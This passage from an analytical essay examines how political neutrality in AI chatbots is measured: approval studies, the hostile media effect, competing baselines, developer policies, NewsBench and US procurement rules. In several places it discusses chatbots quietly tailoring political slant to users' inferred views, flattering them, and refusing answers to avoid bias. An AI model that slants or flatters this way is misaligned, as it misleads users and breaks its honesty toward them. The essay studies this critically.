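| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's default answers were just as even between the sides on average, but they were on the frontier for only one issue, because other answers usually pleased both sides more. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Agreement was easiest on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, where the best answers scored 0.70 with both sides. Agreement was harder on abortion and healthcare.

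The other four models' default answers got more approval from liberals on average, but not on every issue. On vouchers and hate speech, most default answers got more approval from conservatives. Grok's average difference was small, but its default answers got much more approval from liberals on abortion and affirmative action, and much more from conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. All the models' default answers tended to get lower ratings when the question itself was politically charged.

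### The approval cost of balance

People gave the highest approval to answers that argued for their own side. Their approval of the balanced answer was about 0.06 lower on each side, on average. The drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on shifting police funding to social services.

The researchers attribute these large drops to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all, since each side got a paragraph of the same length. Some comments support that explanation, but the drops may have other causes. Paragraphs of equal length can differ in strength, and readers who got the balanced answer also got a much shorter case for their own side.

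The drop was much smaller when the survey asked about fairness instead of approval. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" fell by no more than 2% on average from one-sided to balanced answers, so people thought an answer that took their side was about as fair as one that presented both. This strengthens the doubt about Hall's conclusion, because some of the answers that readers considered unslanted may have been answers they agreed with.

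The same scores show why a developer would be tempted to personalise answers. If a chatbot knows nothing about Ben and argues for a side at random, its expected approval from someone with his views is about 0.61, compared with 0.68 for a balanced answer. If it knows his politics, it can argue his side and get 0.74. The scores don't show whether personalised answers to Ana and Ben could both be neutral, because participants in PARETO all rated answers from one common pool.

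The loss in ordinary use could be larger or smaller than 0.06. Participants came from the online survey panel Prolific and judged replies of about 150 words to other people's questions. People who ask their own questions may care more about the answers, and may have spent months getting used to a chatbot that agrees with them.

### Accuracy, refusals and false balance

People can approve of false answers, which is the most obvious objection to using approval as a standard. Hall accepts this and cites Google's Gemini, which was asked in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society and replied that this was for each individual to decide. Hall thinks models should present the competing views when a question depends on values and state the answer when the evidence is overwhelming, although it is often hard to tell the two kinds of question apart.

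PARETO avoids part of the problem by asking only about policies, such as whether to tax carbon, and leaving out factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. PARETO also predicts that the standard will encourage accuracy, because a misleading argument for one side should lose approval from the other. This would catch errors that one side has a reason to notice, but not mistakes that both sides believe or that neither side knows enough to spot.

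Readers' comments suggest that accuracy played a limited part in their ratings. Of the comments on balanced answers that people liked, 88% praised the respectful tone and 66% the even-handed presentation, while 13% mentioned accuracy and 3% mentioned evidence. For default answers, 24% mentioned accuracy and 10% mentioned evidence. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether maximum equal approval leads people to true beliefs.

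Refusals are a serious problem for measures of perceived slant, since an answer that says nothing gives readers little to call biased. Under maximum equal approval, a refusal fails if both sides would prefer a proper answer. That preference seems likely, but PARETO did not test for it, because none of its eight answer types was a deliberate refusal.

Another objection is that a balanced answer can create false balance by presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence or the moral case clearly favours one. Critics made a similar complaint about the Fairness Doctrine, which required American broadcasters from 1949 to 1987 to present contrasting views on controversial issues. As Hall notes, critics also said the doctrine led networks to avoid such issues altogether.

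Few participants in PARETO complained of false balance. They rated 4% of balanced answers very low, and about a tenth of the comments on those answers made this complaint, or roughly one evaluation in 250. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But the researchers had deliberately chosen issues on which the public is divided and values matter, so the complaint would probably be more common on a question such as whether vaccines cause autism.

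Defenders of the standard also argue on principle that once a view has enough supporters to create a recognisable controversy, leaving it out may drive them away from democratic politics, though *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* makes an exception for cases such as incitement to violence. Stray argues for treating the sides equally because the people on each side have equal dignity, even if their arguments are not equally good.

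This reply justifies including a view better than it justifies giving that view equal weight. If 95% of people support a policy and 5% oppose it, the approval of the 5% counts as much as the approval of the 95%. The researchers think this usefully protects minorities, but they acknowledge that one could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's size. They also discuss the objection that treating a strong group and a weak one equally preserves the imbalance between them. They answer that people often disagree about which side is weaker, and that a chatbot that openly favoured one side would lose the other's trust.

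### Deciding who the sides are

Someone who wants each state to set its own minimum wage may think an answer ignores their view even if Ana and Ben both approve of it. The formula can include approval scores from more groups, but someone has to decide which groups to include.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests a rule based on how many people hold each view. If there are n people and room for k positions, any group of at least n/k people with similar enough views is entitled to representation. In a sample of 1,000 with room for four positions, such a group would need 250 people. Stray thinks surveys could handle perhaps three to five groups in practice, and warns that someone could manipulate a model by making a position seem more popular than it is.

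Even when an issue has only two sides, they may not match the parties. In PARETO, most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the general liberal–conservative divide. An answer about unions could therefore please Democrats and Republicans equally but please supporters of unions much more than opponents, and a study that sorts readers only by party would not detect the difference.

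Stray also thinks that which views deserve space can depend on the user, so meeting the standard sometimes means giving different people different answers. A chatbot need not mention flat-earth arguments to most people who ask about the shape of the planet, but it should give the best of those arguments to someone who believes the earth is flat, alongside the stronger case that it is round.

### The hostile media effect

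Strong partisans tend to think balanced reports are biased against them, which is a difficulty for every measure based on perception. In the best-known demonstration, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. The students rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students 6.7.

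The two groups disagreed about bias partly because they perceived the coverage differently. Pro-Arab students said that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. But the gap in perceived bias remained after Vallone and colleagues adjusted for these differences. The other cause seems to be that partisans expect a fair report to reflect the truth as they understand it. If Ben is convinced that nearly all good evidence counts against a higher minimum wage, he will think that an answer giving each side half the space exaggerates Ana's case.

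Asking neutral people does not solve the problem. Students who called themselves neutral rated the coverage at 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli group's rating, but the better-informed among them gave ratings about midway between those of the two partisan groups. Partisans who considered themselves more knowledgeable perceived more bias against their side.

Later research confirmed the effect in many settings, according to Perloff's review of the first 30 years of studies. Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, combined 46 results from 23 studies and found that opposing groups' ratings of the same report differed by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (g = 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.93). Tests found no sign of publication bias.

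Krismer also describes a relative form of the effect, in which both groups agree on the direction of a report's bias but the group it disfavours thinks the bias is larger. The results of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall fit this pattern, since both parties perceived a leftward slant and Republicans perceived more of it. This agreement on direction is fairly good evidence that the answers leaned left. The extra slant that Republicans reported could come from the answers, the readers or both.

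The hostile media effect limits how much approval any answer can get. Stray suggests that even the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side. A low score on such an issue would not show that the chatbot had answered badly, so approval scores are more useful for comparing answers to the same question than answers to different questions.

The balanced answers in PARETO did far better than that, perhaps because participants got their issues at random and many had no strong feelings about them. Vallone and colleagues likewise found no general effect in pilot studies of articles about the 1980 election, which most readers no longer cared about. But Krismer found no significant relationship across studies between readers' involvement and the size of the effect, so this explanation is uncertain.

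Hiding the models' names may also have helped. Research on hostile perceptions often concerns news from outlets that readers associate with the other side. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022) found that such perceptions affected how biased the news seemed, in *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*. Real users know whether they are talking to Grok or ChatGPT, and this may change how they judge the same words.

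Wording also affects approval. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that when language models edited partisan news to make it less biased, readers on the other side became more receptive to it, though by less than the models predicted. A developer could use such edits to make a fair answer acceptable to more people, but might also be able to make a slanted answer seem neutral by softening its tone without changing which facts it includes.

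Maximum equal approval can favour one side if that side is more suspicious than the other. Suppose that Ben's side distrusts chatbots and marks every answer down by 0.10. In the earlier example, the answer with both cases would then score 0.68 and 0.56, a difference of 0.12. An answer tilted toward Ben's view, which would have scored 0.60 and 0.71 without the distrust, would score 0.60 and 0.61 and count as more neutral. The balanced answers in PARETO received almost equal scores, which suggests that neither side was more suspicious on average. However, the scores would have been the same if one side was more suspicious and the text slightly favoured it.

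## What neutrality is measured from, and who decides

Every measure of slant compares an answer with a baseline. With approval scores, readers supply their own. When Ben calls an answer slanted, he is comparing it with his idea of a fair one, and Ana does the same with hers. Some audits leave their baseline unstated. The Washington Post's audit, for instance, counted an answer as balanced if it contained arguments from both sides. Someone had to decide which arguments were left-leaning and which were right-leaning, and those decisions set the baseline.

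### The status quo as a hidden baseline

People often measure neutrality from existing arrangements without noticing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument about American judges in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In Lochner v. New York (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to 60 hours a week. On Sunstein's reading, the judges treated the terms that employers and workers had agreed under existing property and contract law as natural, so changing those terms seemed to take from one group and give to another, while leaving them alone seemed to favour nobody. But governments make and enforce property and contract law, so the existing terms partly resulted from political choices too.

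The Court later applied two different baselines to the minimum wage. In 1923 it struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., partly because the law made employers pay for a need they had not caused. This treated market wages as the baseline, so a minimum wage took money from employers. In 1937 the Court upheld a similar law from Washington State. The baseline was now a wage that covers the cost of living, and the Court described the absence of a minimum wage as "a subsidy for unconscionable employers".

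A chatbot's answer can contain the same hidden choice. "A higher minimum wage would impose costs on employers" starts from current law, and "a low minimum wage shifts costs onto taxpayers" starts from a living wage. Both sentences could be true, but readers are probably less likely to notice the slant of the first because it starts from what they are used to. Even the question "Should the minimum wage be raised?" prompts people to give reasons for changing the law but not for keeping it.

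The status quo can also be defined in more than one way. The federal minimum wage reached $7.25 in 2009 and stayed there for more than fifteen years, while prices rose by about half. Keeping it at $7.25 changes nothing if the baseline is the figure in the law, but it cuts the wage every year if the baseline is what the wage can buy.

The status quo can still be a reasonable baseline, because everyone can look it up and people have made plans around it. Sunstein's argument shows only that it needs a defence, as any other baseline would.

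### One answer, six baselines

Suppose a chatbot sets out the arguments about the minimum wage and then recommends raising the federal minimum to $12 an hour over four years. The table compares this answer with six possible baselines. The survey result and the party positions are invented.

| Baseline | Where zero lies | Verdict on the $12 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | The $7.25 in the law | Leans left |
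| Midpoint of a political test | Neither agreeing nor disagreeing that the minimum wage should rise | Leans left |
| Public opinion | The median respondent wants $14 | Leans right |
| Party positions | Halfway between one party's $17 and the other's $7 | Neutral |
| Expert consensus | What most economists accept about the effects | No verdict on the recommendation |
| Editors' standards | Both cases presented, with no recommendation | Not neutral, whatever the figure |

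Public opinion has democratic appeal as a baseline, and surveys can measure it. But its midpoint can be a position that hardly anyone holds. If half the public wants $7 and half wants $17, a baseline of $12 matches nobody's view. Majorities also change their minds, and they can be wrong about facts.

Parties' published positions are a convenient baseline, but parties can move it by changing those positions. If the party that wants $17 switched to $25, the midpoint would rise from $12 to $16, and a $12 answer would lean right. A party could therefore make chatbots look biased against it by taking a more extreme position.

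Where experts agree, their consensus is the best baseline for factual claims, such as how many jobs a given wage increase would eliminate. It can't settle how many lost jobs are worth a raise for everyone else. Editors' standards govern how an answer treats a dispute and don't require anyone to find the middle of it, but they still depend on a judgement about which disputes are open.

### The zero point of the Political Compass

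The Political Compass is an online questionnaire with 62 statements and four possible responses, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It gives each person an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian, both on a scale from −10 to +10. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the questionnaire to eight models that anyone can download, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3. They used 14 languages and, for each condition, 300 combinations of wording and format.

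The larger models' default answers were on the economic left and the libertarian side. When the researchers told the models to answer as centrists, the scores stayed fairly close to the defaults. The largest Gemma model's answers became milder but mostly stayed on the same side. Its share of "strongly" responses to economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but its share of left-leaning responses fell only from 71% to 64%. On social statements, its share of libertarian responses went from 70% to 71%.

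Debevc and colleagues suggest that the models effectively treat their default position as centrist. The models may instead have taken "centrist" mainly as an instruction to sound moderate. Either way, the word "centrist" and the zero point of the Political Compass refer to different positions.

There is little basis for treating a score of zero on the test as the true centre. As far as Debevc and colleagues know, nobody has substantially revised the questionnaire since 2001, and there is no reason to think that the average person in any country scores zero. For example, rejecting a statement about racial superiority counts as a libertarian answer, although people of many political views would reject it.

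Random answers also average out to zero. The smallest Gemma model scored close to zero on both scales, and only half of its responses leaned left, as expected from random answers. A developer could therefore get a "neutral" score from a model that ignores the questions.

### Eight Swedish parties

A country's parties offer a more current baseline. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), the Swedish election study mentioned above, took 97 of its 107 issues from voting advice applications, websites that match users' opinions with parties' positions. The other ten were the researchers' own. They combined every issue with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and with neutral, positive and negative framings, which produced 24,717 Swedish prompts for each model.

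A judge model sorted each text into one of five positions, from "only pro" (+2) through balanced (0) to "only con" (−2), or marked it as a refusal. The voting advice applications had already placed each party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on the 97 issues. The distance between a model and a party is then the average gap between their scores. These are some of the results for neutral prompts:

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Centre Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
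|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, though Grok was practically as close to the centre-right Moderates. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology announced that the models usually ended up in the middle of Swedish politics.

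The distances are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. No party can score 0 on an issue, so a perfectly balanced text is always 1 point from a party with a mild position and 2 points from one with a strong position. A model that wrote only balanced texts would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, even though none of its texts favoured that party. This matters most for GPT, which wrote mainly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues.

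The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem. One example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites an argument for one side. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals are politically opposed. No model mostly opposed any proposal that came with a neutral prompt. The scores therefore partly measure a tendency to support whatever is proposed.

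Differences between models are more trustworthy because all six got the same prompts. Grok opposed the third legal gender (−0.46) and supported repealing the act more strongly than the others did (+1.92), so it leaned conservative on both. It also supported making health and education staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other five averaged about zero.

Bruinsma and colleagues contrast their results with a similar American study, in which all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that political context partly explains the difference, because Sweden is generally further left on taxes and welfare. Text that counts as left-leaning when measured against two American parties could fall near the middle of eight Swedish ones. But the issues and the language of the prompts also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the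 baseline.

### The language of the question

Amayuelas and colleagues placed each model's neutral passages between its own arguments for and against a topic, without using parties or questionnaires. For each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic, they used ten neutral passages, ten for and ten against. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two argued sides and used it to locate the neutral passages between them. The average position of the neutral passages is the combination's "neutral point".

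On every topic, the neutral point moved more with the language than with the model, typically 3.4 times as much. The pattern was similar across models, and the average of ten predicted the eleventh's results fairly well (r = 0.61). No language was consistently further to one side, because the shifts depended on the topic. Language explained 11.4% of the variation on democracy but 2.8% on renewable energy.

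Translation may account for some of the shift. Swapping one neutral phrase for a near-synonym, such as "about" for "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for a change of language and 0.09 for a change of model. The study used only one set of translations, so it can't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of the words chosen in translation. The classifier's scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings of individual passages (0.34, compared with 0.64 between human raters), though agreement was better for averages by topic.

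The study measures neutrality against the model's own two arguments in the same language, so the researchers don't have to decide what is left or right in Thailand. But this makes the shifts between languages ambiguous, because if a model writes a milder case against immigration in Thai than in English, the neutral passages can move on the scale even if their content is the same. The study shows that the relation between the neutral passages and the two arguments changes with language, but not that Thai readers get more conservative answers.

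The result matters for personalisation because the language of a question is a signal about the user. If a company tests its single company-wide baseline only in English, a Spanish speaker could get answers that nobody has checked.

### What developers promise

In practice, the companies that train the models make most decisions about the baseline. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* summarises the policy as objectivity by default, especially where political or cultural viewpoints compete, with strong user controls. Under the Model Spec, models should describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, so deciding which sources are reliable is part of setting the baseline.

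The Model Spec ranks its rules by who can change them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an edition in which "Assume an objective point of view" and a rule about presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum are both user-level rules. Users can override user-level rules only explicitly, while lower-ranking guidelines can be overridden implicitly, for instance because of the user's history. So Ben can ask for the case against a higher minimum wage and get it, but his old complaints about payroll taxes should not make the model less objective. If ChatGPT slants its answers toward users' inferred politics, it seems to be breaking OpenAI's rule.

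Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models have some freedom too. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, they may set content preferences and specialised roles, but may not present the model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI makes a stronger promise for its own products, committing never to use system messages in ChatGPT "to intentionally compromise objectivity". The promise covers intentional slant, but a memory note about Ben's restaurant in the system prompt could slant the answer without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

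Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's constitution*, published in January 2026. It compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. It should also avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Operators, the businesses that build on Claude, can adjust these defaults. The central principle in Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* is to treat different political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". The company trains the model to do this and repeats the instruction in the system prompt of every Claude.ai conversation.

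Anthropic's earlier post on paired prompts limits the policy to "our own platforms", so a campaign group's app built on Claude could behave differently from Claude.ai. Both companies' general principles describe how the model should treat a dispute, much like the editors' standards in the table, without mentioning a party, a survey or a point on a scale. The staff who write the tests and training examples have to fill in the details.

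The case for letting developers decide what neutrality is measured from is mostly practical. They can change the model and see how people use it, and if they publish their rules, outsiders can point out violations. Anthropic says it will be open about ways Claude's behaviour departs from its constitution.

But developers have a commercial interest in pleasing users, and in the PARETO study, people approved more of answers that took their side than of balanced ones. A few companies are also setting the baseline for a very large number of people who never chose them to do so. OpenAI warns that if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Deciding which questions count as contested involves the same kind of judgment on a smaller scale.

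### A rulebook written by experts

NewsBench tests how chatbots report political news. Its developer, Forum AI, recruited outsiders to write the standards: senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and former government leaders. Jillian Fisher and Andrew Hall, whose work appears above, helped create the test. Fisher argued that full neutrality is impossible, and Hall measured perceived slant.

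*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) explains how the experts' views became rules. Interviewers showed the experts AI-written answers and asked what had influenced their judgements. A small team turned the recurring reasons into written standards, and other specialists applied these to sample answers. Senior experts settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. The developers then adjusted a judge model until its verdicts matched the experts' closely enough.

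The standards depend on the kind of prompt, because an answer that is fair for one request can be unfair for another. The questions in this table are invented.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Main standard |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | "What is the federal minimum wage?" | Don't treat weak evidence as equal to strong evidence (a general rule) |
| Directed | "Write the case against raising it" | Do what the user asked, since refusing is a failure of neutrality |
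| Loaded | "Why do greedy bosses oppose fair pay?" | Correct the premise without overcorrecting |
| Normative | "Should it be raised?" | Present the sides in a balanced way, without steering |
| Open-ended | "Is the debate more complicated than it seems?" | Don't use talk of nuance as cover for a one-sided answer |

Each answer is first classified as approximately neutral or not. If it is not, a second procedure classifies it as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither, on a scale that so far covers only American politics.

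*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 3,135 prompts in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 83% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 82%, GPT-5.5 75% and Grok 4.3 70%. Among the failures with a clear direction, GPT-5.5 had 15.5 left-leaning answers for every right-leaning one, Claude 12.7 and Gemini 4.9. Grok had 4.2 right-leaning answers for every left-leaning one. These ratios do not measure how strongly the answers lean, and they exclude the majority of answers, which passed.

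The experts applied the rules fairly consistently. Their agreement on neutrality was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.65 on the direction of slant, slightly below Forum AI's own threshold of 0.67, and only 0.39 on whether factual claims were true. The high agreement on neutrality shows that the rules are clear enough to follow, but clear rules can still put the baseline in the wrong place.

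Goldfarb and colleagues reasonably argue that companies can't credibly grade their own products and that regulators rarely know enough to design the criteria. Their argument for relying on experts is less convincing for neutrality. They cite research by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and people get feedback on their judgements. A doctor often learns whether a diagnosis was right, but an editor gets no such feedback on whether an article about the minimum wage was neutral.

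The choice of experts matters for the same reason. Forum AI looks for people with different professional and political backgrounds, but Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might set different standards. Outsiders would find this hard to check because the full flowcharts are proprietary and the test questions are secret. There is a good reason to hide the questions, since companies could otherwise train their models to pass. But without the full flowcharts, a company whose model fails can't see exactly what the model was measured against.

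NewsBench also sent all its prompts with the same system instruction and no user history. Its rules cover what a user asks for, but not how to judge an answer that a stored memory has changed.

### The US government as a buyer

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, not the ones Ana and Ben use at home. In December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, issued instructions for applying the order. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in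 favour of "ideological dogmas".

Agencies have to put both principles into new contracts and, where practicable, add them to existing ones. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the rules there as well. Agencies must collect some documents from every vendor and may ask for more:

| Every vendor must supply | An agency may also ask for |
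|---|---|
| An acceptable use policy | Details of training and system prompts |
| A model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores | Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired political prompts |
| Guides or tutorials for users | Information about controls, such as custom instructions and source citations |
| A way for users to report violations | Changes that a reseller made to the model |

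The optional list also includes training that took place abroad and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. Bias test results are optional too, so a vendor can meet the minimum without showing that anyone measured its model's slant. OMB does not set a scale, a zero point or a pass mark. In practice, the developer sets much of the baseline, and its own documents serve as the evidence.

### Whether inferred personalisation falls under the exception

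The neutrality principle has an exception that is directly relevant to personalisation. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". OMB does not define any of these terms.

Suppose Ben works at a federal agency whose chatbot draws on users' past chats. If he asks for the case against a higher minimum wage, or sets a custom instruction to argue from a free-market point of view, he has clearly prompted the judgment in the answer. It is harder to say whether he has prompted it when he asks a neutral question and the chatbot gives a conservative answer because it has inferred his politics from old chats.

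The more natural reading is that Ben prompted an answer about the minimum wage and the system added the politics. On a broader reading, he also prompted that judgment because he typed the old chats, but this would excuse almost any personalised slant.

Inferred personalisation probably also fails the "readily accessible" part of the exception, unless the chatbot discloses in or beside the answer that it has tailored the political content. A vendor could argue that a public statement about personalisation is enough, because the executive order lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. But the exception requires the judgments themselves to be accessible. A memory summary might show Ben that the system has stored information about his restaurant without showing him that the answer left out the case for a raise.

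It may not need the exception, however, because the ban covers only judgments that developers encode intentionally. If a model learned to agree with users as a side effect of training on human ratings, the developer could say the effect was unintended. That defence is weaker if the developer measured the effect before releasing the model.

A later contract clause is stricter. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, requires that default responses favour no party, ideology or viewpoint "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective". An inference from Ben's old chats is not an explicit request. This part of the clause also applies regardless of the developer's intent, so an accidental slant would seem to violate it.

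Contractors must test for bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check compliance again at least once a year unless the government sets another schedule. The Department of Energy can withhold payment from contractors that don't fix violations. For now, the clause does not apply to the large management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories. The OMB memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

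### Government as the judge of neutrality

A government can reasonably set conditions for what it buys, and voters can remove it if they dislike the conditions. It can also demand documents that journalists and researchers can't. But the people who run a government belong to a party, so they have a side in disputes between parties. The title of the executive order names a fault that its supporters associate with the left. A later president could keep the word "neutral" and change what agencies look for.

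Officials can also pressure companies without a formal rule. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, and that the company had to prove its political neutrality. A developer that wants government contracts has a reason to adopt the current administration's baseline in the product it sells to everyone, since training a separate model for one customer is expensive.

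Governments elsewhere have made different choices. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", which openly makes the state's ideology the baseline. The European Union's AI Act treats systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, but does not define a neutral political answer. A general-purpose chatbot whose answers shift toward each user's politics may not count as high-risk under this rule, because its developer did not intend it to influence votes.

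## Whether different answers to different users can all be neutral

Companies, expert panels and governments mostly look for one baseline that applies to everybody. A chatbot that knows its users could instead use a separate baseline for each of them. Its answers to Ana and Ben about the minimum wage might then both count as neutral, even if Ana's leans toward the unions and Ben's leans toward employers. We need exact definitions to tell when such answers are fairly called neutral and when they only flatter the user.

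### Three properties

Let s(u) be the average slant of the answers that user u receives when the same question is asked repeatedly, since answers vary from run to run. Slant is measured on one fixed scale, where negative numbers mean a slant to the left. Let b(u) be that user's baseline, a point on the same scale.

- *Common-baseline neutrality*: s(u) = b for every user, where b is a single baseline that all users share.
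- *Relative neutrality*: s(u) = b(u) for every user, where b(u) can differ between users or groups.
- *Invariance across users*: s(u) = s(v) for any two users u and v.

Fisher and colleagues define close equivalents of invariance and relative neutrality. Uniform neutrality is stricter than invariance because it requires that users get much the same answer, as well as the same slant. Reflective neutrality is relative neutrality with the user's own politics as the baseline.

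Relative neutrality can make personalisation compulsory. If s(Ana) = b(Ana) and s(Ben) = b(Ben), subtracting one equation from the other gives

s(Ben) − s(Ana) = b(Ben) − b(Ana)

For both answers to be neutral, they must differ by exactly as much as the users' baselines do. If Ana's baseline is −1 and Ben's is +1, their answers must differ by 2 points, and a chatbot that gave them the same answer would be slanted for at least one of them.

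Invariance does not depend on a baseline. If every answer has slant b + c, where b is the baseline and c is the lean common to all users, then s(u) − s(v) = (b + c) − (b + c) = 0, whatever the value of c. A chatbot that leans left by the same amount with everybody therefore satisfies invariance. Common-baseline neutrality is stricter, because it also requires c to be zero.

The table applies the properties to four pairs of answers, with 0 as the common baseline and −1 and +1 as the separate ones.

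| Ana's answer | Ben's answer | Average | Common-baseline neutrality | Relative neutrality | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | No | No | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | No | No | No |

Three of the four pairs average zero, but only one of them contains a balanced answer. The average also depends on who uses the product. If 60% of users resemble Ana and get answers scored −1, and 40% resemble Ben and get answers scored +1, the average is −0.2 instead of zero.

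In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) gives a similar example about abortion, using a scale from 0 to 10. A system that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone a balanced answer and one that agrees with each user could all average 5, since researchers typically score a refusal at the midpoint. Timoneda therefore records separately whether a system takes a position and which position it takes. A chatbot could give the same answer to everyone it answers and still refuse one side more often.

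Setting b(u) equal to s(u) for every user makes any set of answers relatively neutral. Relative neutrality is therefore meaningful only if someone fixes the baselines beforehand, for reasons that do not depend on the answers.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Research on how AI systems should handle disagreement offers another way to sort these ideas. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* contrasts Overton pluralism, in which an answer sets out all reasonable views, with two alternatives. A model has *steerable pluralism* if its answers faithfully reflect an attribute that someone specifies, such as a school of thought. It has *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as a reference population would. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* writes distributional pluralism as

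P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer, g the reference group, M the model and H the humans in the group.

Suppose that 60% of the public wants a higher minimum wage and 40% does not. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot would give Ana and Ben the same survey of views. A steerable one would argue the union case for Ana if she asked for it. A distributional one would argue for a higher minimum wage in 60% of its answers and against it in 40%. Distributional answers help researchers simulate an opinion poll, but each reader would get only one side, chosen at random.

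A model can also satisfy distributional pluralism while flattering its users. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* describes two groups of equal size, one that chooses an option with probability 0.8 and one that chooses it with probability 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities still matches the overall figure of 0.5 but misses each group's figure by 0.6. Checking the groups separately would reveal the error. But a chatbot that gave each group the opinions its members already hold would pass both checks, and neither Ana nor Ben would learn why the other disagrees.

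Quiet personalisation most resembles steerable pluralism, with the user's inferred politics as the attribute, but no one has requested the steering. The *Roadmap* warns that broad attributes encourage stereotypes. A chatbot that infers "conservative" from Ben's complaints about payroll taxes might give him answers that reflect views on immigration he does not hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* classes personalisation as a related but separate field, because predicting one person's preferences well does not show that a system represents disagreement between people.

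### The argument for separate baselines

The best argument for relative neutrality draws on several ways in which users differ:

1. Balance depends on which dispute an answer is about, and people in different countries have different disputes.
2. People start with different knowledge, so a text can inform one reader well and another badly.
3. People's circumstances differ, and so do the facts that matter to them.
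4. Some people ask for a particular viewpoint, and a useful assistant should provide it.
5. Therefore a fair answer to one user can sit at a different point on the scale from a fair answer to another.

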